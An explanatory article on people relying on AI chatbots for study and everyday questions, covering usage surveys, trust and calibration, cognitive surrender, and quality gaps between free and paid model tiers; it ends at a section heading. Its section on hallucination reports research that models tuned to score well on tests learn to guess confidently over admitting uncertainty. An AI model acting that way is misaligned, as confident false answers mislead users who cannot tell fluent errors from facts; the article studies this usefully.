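# Relying on AI chatbots for learning and everyday questions, and the unequal quality of their answers

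## How people use chatbots to study and to look things up

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released to the public in 2022. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. People type in a homework problem, a symptom or a question about a recipe, and within seconds they get a single written answer that looks complete, rather than the list of pages a search engine would give them to choose from. The quality of the answer depends on the question and on the underlying system, which the user cannot see.

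Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that chatbots are the default source for learning and everyday questions for some people and some tasks, but not for others, although they are now commonly described as the default.

### Everyday questions

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot and about a quarter use one daily. The most common use is looking for information, which about four in ten adults do, or roughly four in five chatbot users. Among adults with a job, 38% use chatbots for work, while only 13% of all adults get news from them.

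Chatbot use drops sharply with age, from 66% of adults under 30 and 61% of those aged 30 to 49 to 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and older. About half of adults under 50 look up information with a chatbot, compared with a fifth of those 65 and older. Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Chatbots are therefore not a default source for most retired Americans, though for a 25-year-old they are at least one of the ordinary places to look.

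Even people who have never opened ChatGPT may well have taken an answer from a language model while believing they had only searched the web. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had.

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but OpenAI has the messages themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI released, sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. One of the co-authors gives the detailed shares in the newsletter forklightning. "Seeking information", which covers facts about people, places and things as well as products and recipes, accounts for 21.3% of messages and is the closest substitute for a web search. "Practical guidance" accounts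 for 28.3%, and its largest part is tutoring and teaching, at 10.2% of all messages. That is more than 260 million messages a day, a number that rises and falls with the school year. College-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and over a quarter of theirs concern learning, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

What people use ChatGPT for has changed over time. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the same study from the United Nations University, reports that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of messages. OpenAI's newer data show a smaller rise, with about one consumer message in five now seeking information, as Southern (2026) reported in October in *ChatGPT Data*. Writing has dropped from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice now leads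 with 28.1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Work-related requests have also fallen, from 51.6% to 32.2% of the consumer total, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, so people increasingly use ChatGPT for personal questions, where no colleague or editor will check the answer.

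News is the clearest exception. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey by a research centre at Oxford, 10% of respondents get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Even among the youngest respondents, the weekly figure is only 17%. Only 1% of all respondents call chatbots their main source of news. When the institute asked people who use chatbots for news why they do so, 24% said chatbots are the first place they go for most things.

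### Students

Nearly all university students say they use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates whom the Higher Education Policy Institute polled in December 2025. In the poll, 95% said they use AI in some way and 94% said they use it to help with assessed work, most commonly to get a concept explained (61%). When asked to compare AI with their other sources, such as textbooks, lecture notes and web pages, 37% said they lean towards AI, 34% lean towards the other sources and 29% use both equally. Only 8% said they mostly use AI and rarely use anything else.

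American figures are lower and vary more. The polling firm Gallup and the Lumina Foundation put weekly use among US undergraduates at 57%. A survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher put the figure at 84% at a single university in spring 2026, according to the blogger levon003 (2026) in *Research paper*.

The most detailed recent survey data come from *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, by two Dartmouth College economists (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026). They surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 incoming Dartmouth students, and a national sample of 1,003 US college students. They asked about specific tasks, and for each one, whether the students' peers use AI for it and whether the students do themselves. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives the national results.

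| Task | Do it themselves | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Have difficult concepts explained | 61% | 58% |
| Summarise assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Outline papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Draft essays | 23% | 54% |
| Get problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Paste AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% |

The two columns are similar at the top but diverge as the task gets more embarrassing. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon suggest that students either hide their own cheating or overestimate how often others cheat. They add that respondents may have reported the worst thing they had seen anyone do. All of these probably contribute, so 8% looks like a minimum for the share of students who paste in text, and 50% looks like a poor estimate of it. The figure for explanations is more reliable because students have little reason to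 lie about it. Asking for explanations is also the use that matters most for what follows, because a student who asks for an explanation is poorly placed to judge it.

Other evidence suggests that students' own accounts of their AI use are too favourable. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that students at one selective US college use AI mainly for explanations and feedback and less for producing finished work. By contrast, researchers at the University of Southern California found that most students use chatbots to shortcut assignments unless their professors steer them towards more thoughtful use (Medzerian, 2025, *AI is changing how students learn*). *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) notes the same mismatch in the wider literature, where self-report surveys show little change in how students learn but small studies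 of actual behaviour find widespread AI use.

The clearest evidence against the "default source" description comes from students below university level. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Seven in ten use AI for schoolwork. But when asked what they usually do first when stuck, 26% said they ask a teacher or parent, 25% try to work it out alone, 14% ask a friend, and only 10% open an AI tool. Another 12% run a web search that comes with an AI summary, so at most about a fifth of teenagers see AI text at that first step.

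Estimates of how many school students use AI vary considerably. The research organisation RAND found 62% using it for homework help in December 2025, up from 48% a few months before, according to the blog post *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026). Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that "up to 84%" of US high-school students used AI by the middle of 2025. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because RAND surveyed students from middle school to college and asked about homework help, while the Stanford figure is the top of a range. Both estimates put use well above half, but neither shows that students go to a chatbot before they go to a person.

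### What people say about trust, and what they do

In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 US adults, reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% said they had a lot of trust in information from AI, 45% had some, 31% not much and 19% none. Trust was much higher among people who use AI daily in their private lives, 80% of whom had at least some trust in it, compared with 20% of those who never use it. The Reuters Institute found the same pattern for news. It reported that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

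NORC's analysts take this to mean that familiarity builds confidence. That may be true, but a single poll cannot show which leads to the other. People who already trust AI may be more likely to start using it, and people who have found a serious mistake in its answers may stop. Even among daily users, one in five has little or no trust in information from AI.

Trust also depends on the task. Whitford reports that 55% of the national student sample would never trust AI with personal or social decisions and 63% would never trust it with medical ones, though many of the same students let it explain their coursework. In Britain, students are becoming less worried about errors. Stephenson and Armstrong asked them what makes them less likely to use AI for their studies, and the share who named false results fell from 51% to 35% in a year. Better models or habit could explain the drop.

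The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through from a news answer to the original source. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who never use the service in question, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the share of chatbot news users who regularly open the source must be around four in ten. This is self-reported, so the true figure may well be lower. Chatbot users who do click through are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the story. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot to assess whether a news source is reliable.

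Teenagers' habits are similarly mixed. Of those who use AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes use an answer exactly as it comes, 35% correct or improve an answer from what they know, and 43% have the AI check work they have already finished. (They could pick more than one reply.) Pupils can correct an answer this way only if they already know something about the subject, and they get little help with judging other answers. Only 26% of all the teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

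### Models, products and tiers

The phrase "I asked ChatGPT" doesn't specify what produced the answer. The *model* is the trained system that generates the text. The *product* is the website or app around it, which often includes a web search that gives the model extra material. A *tier* is a level of access to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists ChatGPT's plans for individuals as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. One product may contain several models of different strength, and the user's tier helps determine which one answers.

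Pew's figures show how many Americans use ChatGPT (44%) or Gemini (about a quarter), but not which model within each product they relied on.

### Why a false statement reads like a true one

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how passages in an enormous body of text continue. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the question is about the capital of France, many training passages point to the same word. If it is about the birthday of a little-known scholar, the training text largely determines the form of the sentence but not the date. The result is a fluent sentence with a plausible date, which may be wrong. The same process produces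 true and false sentences, so their tone doesn't show which are true. An invented statement of this kind is usually called a *hallucination*.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Part of their explanation is statistical. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts, and a fact that appears only once in the training text gives it very little information to learn from. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error rate on such facts after the initial training will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

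That result concerns a model fresh from its initial training. Developers then train it further, and could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is the better strategy at any chance above zero, as it is for a student in a multiple-choice exam without penalties for wrong answers. Of ten influential tests that the four researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a developer who tunes a model to rank highly on them will end up with a model that guesses.

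Kalai and colleagues propose changing how answers are marked. Suppose the instructions say to answer only when more than 75% confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus three for a wrong one. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, so "I don't know" is the better answer. In general, if *t* is the confidence the examiner demands, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. This argument concerns incentives and does not establish how often any given chatbot errs. Kalai and colleagues also stress that it does not imply hallucination is inevitable, since a system that looks facts up, or declines to answer when it cannot, can avoid many of these errors.

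### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish between trust, reliance and calibration, which people conflate in everyday speech. *Trust* is an attitude, how strongly a person expects the answers to be right. *Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting an answer or acting on it. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches how often the answers are right.

Suppose a man on a station platform asks a chatbot whether his ticket is valid on an earlier train. It answers yes, and although he has doubts about chatbots, he gets on because the train is about to leave. He has relied on the chatbot while trusting it little. If the answer was wrong and the conditions were printed on his ticket, this was also *overreliance*, because he adopted a wrong answer that a feasible check would have corrected. One journey cannot show whether he is well calibrated. If he feels 90% sure of such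 answers and six in ten are correct, he trusts them too much. He is just as badly calibrated if he expects most of them to be wrong when nine in ten are right, and he wastes time on unnecessary checks.

This distinction explains how people can use chatbots daily and report little trust in them without contradicting themselves, and it is a reason not to treat low trust in a poll as evidence of careful use. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and routine use in a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and less critical thinking in their coursework, and previous experience with the tools did not protect against this. These self-reports cannot establish that trust and routine use caused the lower reflection and critical thinking,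 but they are evidence against the assumption that people learn to handle chatbots well simply by using them a lot.

To judge how far to trust a chatbot, people need to find out which of its answers were wrong. Someone who gets wrong advice about train tickets finds out quickly, when an inspector checks their ticket. But someone who accepts a false date for a history essay, or a slightly wrong account of how vaccines work, may never discover the mistake and so keep believing that the chatbot has been right every time.

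## Four views of whether this reliance is a problem

People who seldom find out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong may still be no worse off for asking. They may have had no better source, or the answers may be good enough that occasional mistakes hardly matter. Writers on the subject have taken four broad positions, and several writers hold more than one.

### Most reliance is reasonable

Defenders of this reliance say that without a chatbot, the same person would have guessed, skimmed the first search result or given up. They consider an answer that is usually right a large improvement on that, even if nobody checks it.

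This view gets some unexpected support from the paper that gave uncritical reliance its best-known name, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They call such reliance "not inherently irrational" and add that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Nave was blunter in a conference call that April, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). When the AI is right, he said, "it makes sense to surrender to it", because people then get more done and do it faster.

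The economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University proposes using chatbots to teach classes that a college doesn't offer. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), he gave the example of the University of Austin, a small college that offers about 30 classes a semester, none of them on Tudor England. When he asked students during a talk there who would want such a class, seven or eight raised their hands. He suggested letting them take it with a chatbot, which would draw up the reading list, set quizzes and mark the papers. A human coach, who need not be an expert on the Tudors, would help them structure the course and could certify the result at the end. Each extra student would cost almost nothing.

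Cowen compares a course taught by a chatbot with no course at all, which is the real choice for most people who want to learn something and have no tutor. He would let students try such classes and judge success by whether they come back for more, much as Adam Smith wanted professors to compete for students. This test is weaker than his comparison, because enrolment would show whether students like the classes, and students can like a class that teaches them little. Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast and is president of Shalem College in Israel, admired a tutor that never gets tired or bored. He doubted that it could replace classmates in every subject, since some of his students read the *Iliad* after coming back from a war.

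The philosopher Dan Williams extends the argument from students to the public. He argues that social media moved influence away from experts and towards the crowd, and that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion." Roper (2026) quotes this with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* An article excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* likens chatbots to radio and television, which elites and experts had largely to themselves because they were so hard to enter.

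About one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for answers around the time of the 2024 general election. A study by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. Defenders of chatbots need this kind of comparison because most people would otherwise have used a search engine. However, the study found no clear advantage for chatbots, and it covered only politics.

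Skilled users can do better than a draw. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Mike Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for some fifteen years, describes using a paid chatbot to catch a mistake by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. PolitiFact had reported that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, was wrong to state that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the Nobel ceremony. The medicine prize is *announced* first, but the physics prize is *presented* first. A video of the ceremony confirmed this, and PolitiFact updated its article. However, Caulfield used his own 3,500-word prompt and challenged the answer several times before he went to the video. His success shows what chatbots can do in expert hands, but it is little evidence of whether accepting a first reply is safe.

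Defenders also deny that ordinary users are naive. People who get news from chatbots "know the answers they are getting are not perfect", the Northwestern University researcher Nick Hagar says in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). They keep asking anyway. But people can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones to doubt. Powell, in *AI chatbots as learning tools*, accepts that people will learn from chatbots but objects to Cowen's advice to readers that a chatbot is smarter than most books and they should just start asking it questions. Powell argues that how far to trust a reply depends on how settled the topic is, how deep the reader wants to go and how serious a mistake would be.

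### People stop judging

Shaw and Nave call uncritical reliance *cognitive surrender*. They start from the distinction between quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. Both happen in a person's head, so Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that happens outside it, in an AI system. They study how people combine this reasoning with their own.

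One way is *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking. A woman who wants to buy a flat might use a calculator to work out the monthly payments, then decide for herself whether she can afford them. In cognitive surrender, she asks a chatbot whether she can afford the flat and adopts its answer as her own. Nave stresses in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that people do this without recognising that they have handed over the decision. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, warns software engineers that most of them move from offloading to surrender without noticing, until the AI's output has become their own and they feel there is nothing left to check.

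The definition concerns how a person came by an answer, not whether it was right, so someone who copies a correct answer without thinking has surrendered as much as someone who copies a wrong one. Following good advice is usually rational, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. When the advice is good, an observer cannot easily tell a person who has stopped judging from one who has judged the source and found it reliable. Surrender is visible only when the answers are wrong, so Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong.

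People have always deferred to experts, and few patients check what a doctor tells them, but Shaw argues that relying on a chatbot is different. An expert knows one field and keeps limited hours. A doctor may also hesitate, qualify a statement or admit to not knowing, which prompts the patient to think. A chatbot will answer on any subject at any hour and seldom hesitates. The mathematician Terence Tao, discussing AI answers in his own field in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), says that an AI usually gives no good indication of how confident it is. Marcoccia and colleagues are concerned with the user's own doubt. In their experiments, people almost lost their readiness to say "I don't know" once they could ask a chatbot. A person who admits to not knowing may keep looking for an answer, and at least does not act on a false one.

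Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) take the worry further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

A chatbot's model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and readers treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. This habit serves them fairly well with other people, but it can mislead them there too. In a classic mock-trial study, jurors rated the more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. A chatbot's single answer may also hide disagreement among its sources, whereas a list of search results would prompt readers to compare them.

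Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that better models will not solve the problem. They write that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and grows more dangerous as systems improve, because a more persuasive system makes it easier to mistake fluency for reliability. Shaw and Nave are less alarmed. They describe surrender as "a design and education challenge" and accept that deferring to a better system can be the right choice. This difference reflects a disagreement about whether judging for oneself is valuable in its own right or only as a way to reach true beliefs. In *There is no oracle*, Henderson firmly takes the first view, arguing that people should refuse to hand over the responsibility of inquiry and should not want machines to take it from them even if machines could.

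Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument for epistemia includes the claim that a language model must always produce an answer and cannot detect when it lacks the information to give one. Kalai and colleagues, who blame much hallucination on tests that reward guessing, think instead that a model can learn to decline to answer. If they are right, chatbots could supply some of the doubt that Shaw and Tao find missing.

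The part of the argument about readers would still hold. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) points out that plausible guesses are indispensable to inquiry. The trouble starts when a product presents such a guess as a final result, without showing the uncertainty behind it. On this account, the fault lies more with design and wider habits of consumption than with gullible individuals.

### People trust a weak model as if it were a strong one

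Arguments about whether to trust "the chatbot" tend to overlook the differences between versions. In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, published on the AI news site The Decoder, Matthias Bastian writes that many people do not realise how much quality differs between tiers because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". He was commenting on OpenAI's decision to give free users the smallest model in its GPT-5.6 family.

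OpenAI objected that this model was better than the one free users had before, so it was "not accurate" to describe them as restricted to a weaker experience. Bastian accepted that the free tier had improved but stood by the main point. OpenAI was comparing free ChatGPT with the free version of earlier months, while Bastian was comparing it with what subscribers get. Bastian's comparison matters more for misplaced trust, because someone who has used the best model, or read about what it can do, may well expect the same accuracy from the free one.

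Caulfield put the Nobel claim into the free version of Google's AI Mode, which confused the order of announcement with the order of presentation, much as PolitiFact had done. A version that costs 20 dollars a month got it right. He says that many reporters and even fact-checkers don't pay for a model, or know that paying makes a difference. But one question is weak evidence of an average gap between free and paid versions. Caulfield had also switched the paid version to a slower "thinking" mode, so the better answer may be due as much to the mode as to the subscription.

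According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most users do not know that models differ in capability, and those who do often cannot tell which one suits their question. The article cites no survey to support this. People have also learnt to expect faster technology to be better, according to the article. The strongest models can take minutes to answer, so anyone who judges by speed will prefer the weaker ones.

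In the same way, people with good reason to trust an AI on one subject can extend that trust to another where the reason no longer applies. In the Capitol Forum call, Shaw described people who see an AI write good computer code and then come to rely on it for questions about mental health, where its accuracy may be very different.

This complicates the argument about people who have no tutor. A nearly free tutor is most valuable to people who cannot pay for a human one, but they are probably also the least likely to pay for a chatbot. Cowen is aware of the difference, since he wants students to learn which advanced model to ask, but a student on a free tier may not have that choice.

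### Right answers can displace the effort of learning

Even a chatbot that was never wrong could leave a student knowing less. A pupil might ask why ice floats, read a correct explanation, find it clear and move on. A week later, the pupil has to explain on a test why lakes freeze from the top down. The pupil can do this only if they remember the explanation, and they might have remembered it better if they had first spent a few minutes guessing and struggling.

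Caulfield, who thinks highly of AI for checking facts, also holds a version of this view. The blog post *Mike Caulfield in The Atlantic* summarizes his comparison of chatbots to satellite navigation, which gets drivers where they are going without teaching them the geography. He proposes a rule, "no answers from nowhere", under which a chatbot would give people a map of what is known and what others think, and let them find their own way through it. He admits that this is less convenient, and says the inconvenience is intended.

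Cowen partly agrees. He told Roberts that most people may not need to write unaided for its own sake, but they do need to think, and writing "is a great path to thinking". So he would have students write some papers with AI and some without.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave's worry extends beyond coursework. He compares critical thinking to a muscle and fears that people will lose it through comfort, just as many have lost other capacities through air conditioning and motor transport. Shaw and Nave's paper cites an endoscopy study in which doctors who had got used to AI help became worse at diagnosis without it. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other causes.

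The comparison with older technology can also support the opposite conclusion. People have stopped washing clothes by hand and finding their way from memory, as Nave himself observes, and few of them mind. Losing a skill harms only someone who needs it or wanted to acquire it. A traveller who asks whether a ticket is valid wants to catch a train and doesn't want to learn the fare rules, but a medical student who asks about a diagnosis will eventually have to diagnose patients.

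How people use the chatbot matters too. In *Reading with AI*, the economist Arnold Kling describes going through books with one. He suggests examples to test his own understanding, asks for critiques of the author's main themes and follows up other readings. He warns that this takes more time and effort than asking for a summary. The same chatbot will also provide a summary, and a tired student the night before a deadline will probably ask for one.

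### When checking an answer pays

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. Let *p* be the chatbot's accuracy, meaning the chance that an answer is right, and let *c* be the cost of checking it. A check helps only if the answer is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, and if the check then finds the error, which has a probability of *d*. In that case it saves the user *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer. On average, then, checking pays when

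(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check takes one minute (*c* = 1), a wrong answer wastes ten minutes (*L* = 10), and a check finds four out of five errors (*d* = 0.8). If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes, less than the minute it takes. If it is right 80% of the time, the average check saves 0.20 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 minutes and is worth doing. Checking breaks even at an accuracy of 87.5%.

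| Accuracy of the chatbot | Minutes lost over 100 questions, never checking | Minutes lost over 100 questions, always checking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 110 |
| 80% | 200 | 140 |

Someone who uses the strong model and never checks is behaving sensibly. If the same person moves to the weak model and keeps the habit, they lose an extra hour per hundred questions, and the answers look no different. Bastian's complaint can therefore apply to people who are neither lazy nor foolish but who formed their habits on a better model than the one they use now.

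Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, see a danger even for people who stay with the better model. They describe an *accuracy paradox*, in which people rely more on a more accurate model and verify its answers less, so the remaining errors are more likely to do harm. The illustrative numbers partly support this. A person who checks nothing from the strong model acts on 5 wrong answers in a hundred, while a person who checks everything from the weak model acts on 4, because the checks miss one error in five. But the user of the strong model still loses only 50 minutes, compared with 140 for the user of the weak model.

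The paradox becomes serious when a single mistake can do great damage. For a question about the dose of a medicine, *L* might be 100. Checking then saves an average of 4 minutes even at 95% accuracy, and the habit of not checking, which works for recipes, becomes dangerous. This calculation illustrates Powell's point about stakes.

The result also depends on who checks. A beginner might catch only three errors in ten (*d* = 0.3). Checking an answer from the weak model would then save just 0.6 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. A beginner therefore has a sound reason not to check, and will act on all 20 wrong answers. Telling such students to check more will not help unless checking also becomes easier or more effective.

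The calculation leaves out much of what the critics care about. It assumes that users know *p*, at least roughly, although the replies give little indication of it. It also assumes that users consider whether to check, but Shaw and Nave worry that they don't. Finally, it assigns no value to the effort itself. If working through an answer teaches a student something worth *b*, the condition becomes (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* + *b* > *c*, and the effort can be worthwhile even when every answer is right.

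### The facts on which the views depend

Evidence cannot settle whether people should judge for themselves when a machine would judge better. But most of the disagreement is about facts, starting with which model answers a free user's question and how often it is wrong on the kinds of question people ask. If free models make mistakes at nearly the same rate as paid ones, the gap that bothers Bastian hardly matters for everyday use. If they make several times as many, Cowen's nearly free tutor is much worse for people who cannot pay.

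A second uncertainty is whether people notice wrong answers, and whether they check more when an error is likely or would be serious. If they do, their reliance looks like the informed trade-off that Hagar describes. If they follow wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, Shaw and Nave's account fits better, and the benefit of using a chatbot depends almost entirely on the quality of the model.

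For learners, it matters whether they still believe a wrong explanation after the conversation ends, and whether a correct one leaves them able to solve the next problem alone. Whether relying on a chatbot is a problem may depend on the alternative, since a chatbot could teach them less than a good teacher would, but far more than they would learn without help.

Finally, can anything get people to check selectively, so that they rely on the answers that deserve it and doubt the rest? Shaw and Nave's hope that design and education can deal with surrender depends on this being possible.

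## Which model answers free and paying users

In December 2026, free ChatGPT users get answers from OpenAI's Luna model. Plus and Pro subscribers get answers from Sol, a stronger model, and can have it spend longer on a question. This split is a few months old. For most of the year before August 2026, free and paying users started with the same default model, and subscribers mainly got higher limits and better access to reasoning modes.

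More Americans use ChatGPT than any other chatbot, and its history is fairly easy to trace because OpenAI publishes dated notes on changes to it. Google's AI Mode also has free and paid versions, and they gave different answers to Caulfield's Nobel question. But each company sets its own defaults and limits, so readers can't reliably infer from ChatGPT's arrangements which model answers in Gemini, Claude or Copilot.

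### From the question to the reply

When a student asks ChatGPT what caused the First World War, the software first checks which models the student's plan includes. Questions from free accounts go to the default model. Subscribers can choose another model from a menu.

The next choice is how much the model reasons before it answers. In the quick mode, which OpenAI calls Instant, the model starts writing the answer straight away. In a *reasoning mode*, it first writes out intermediate steps, such as a plan, a calculation or a check on a first attempt, and then uses them to write the answer. Higher settings take longer and use up a subscriber's allowance faster, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). In some versions of ChatGPT the user chooses the mode, while in others a *router*, a program that examines each question, sends it to a quick or a slow model.

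The software combines the user's question with OpenAI's instructions, the earlier conversation and any uploaded material into one text for the model. The maximum length of this text is called the *context window*. In the first half of 2026, the quick mode had a window of 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. A token is a word or part of a word, so the free window held roughly 12,000 English words. A student who pasted in a long chapter and then asked ten questions about it could run out of room on the free plan but have plenty left on Pro.

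The model may then search the web by writing a query, which the software runs. The software adds text from the results to the context, and the model carries on writing. Free users have web search too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Searching lets the model work from a page instead of from what it learned in training, although it can still pick a bad page or misread what it finds.

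Finally, ChatGPT limits how much each person can use it. Someone who reaches a limit may have to wait, or a smaller *fallback model* may take over in the same conversation. With GPT-5.5, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before a mini version took over. Free users had a lower limit, which varied with demand. The top plans have fallbacks too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers who pay $200 a month to the older GPT-5.6, at a medium thinking level, when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI's strongest option for chats.

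People can also use ChatGPT's models without opening its website, because Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, can pass questions to ChatGPT. 9to5Mac reports that Apple moved those requests from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with iOS 26. Voice conversations use separate models. When OpenAI introduced new ones in July 2026, subscribers got GPT-Live-1 and free users got GPT-Live-1 mini.

### Why smaller models make more mistakes

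Everything a model learns in training has to fit into its adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Well-known facts appear thousands of times in the training text, in many different wordings, so even a small model learns them. Rare facts are hard for any model, and one with fewer parameters is less likely to retain them. A free user given a smaller model is therefore at no disadvantage when asking about something famous, but may well get a worse answer when asking who designed the town hall in a small Belgian town.

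Small models can also have older knowledge. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the training text for GPT-5 ran to 30 September 2024 and the text for GPT-5 mini to 30 May 2024. The Paris Olympics took place between those dates, so GPT-5 mini needed a web search to answer questions about the winners.

A larger model usually does more calculation for each word it writes, which helps with problems that take several steps. Reasoning modes also help, by letting the model write the steps down. Small differences in reliability add up over a long problem. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get ten steps in a row right about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. These figures apply only if the model never catches its own mistakes, but sometimes it does, which is partly why reasoning modes are useful.

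Search can make up for missing knowledge, so a small model that finds the right page may answer better than a large one that doesn't search. But a quick mode has little time to search, compare pages and detect disagreements between them. It may also answer without searching when it should have looked something up.

Accuracy depends on more than a model's size. Training methods improve, so a new small model can be more accurate than an older, larger one. OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but in OpenAI's own tests, Luna made far fewer factual errors than the default model it replaced.

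Companies serve small models because they are cheap and quick to run. A bigger model needs more computing power for each word of an answer. Reasoning multiplies the cost because the model has to produce intermediate steps too. If it writes 3,000 words of reasoning before a 300-word answer, it produces about eleven times as much text as the answer alone. A billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). If each of them sent ten messages, an extra tenth of a cent per answer would cost the company ten million dollars a week.

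### Free and paid ChatGPT before the router

In 2023, free ChatGPT users had GPT-3.5, while people who paid $20 a month for Plus could use the much stronger GPT-4. In May 2024, OpenAI began giving free users a limited number of messages with its new flagship model, GPT-4o. Once they had used these up, they were switched to a smaller model. From July that year the smaller model was GPT-4o mini, which was replaced by GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

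This narrowed the gap between free and paying users but made the free product less consistent. In 2023 a free user always got the weaker model. A year later the same person might get one of the best available models and a small one on the same day, and so might form an opinion of ChatGPT from the better model's answers and apply it to the small model's.

After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, subscribers could choose from a growing list of models, but names such as o3 and o4-mini didn't make clear which to use. Most subscribers stayed with the default. Before August 2025, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model, although they were paying for access to several.

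### The router of August 2025

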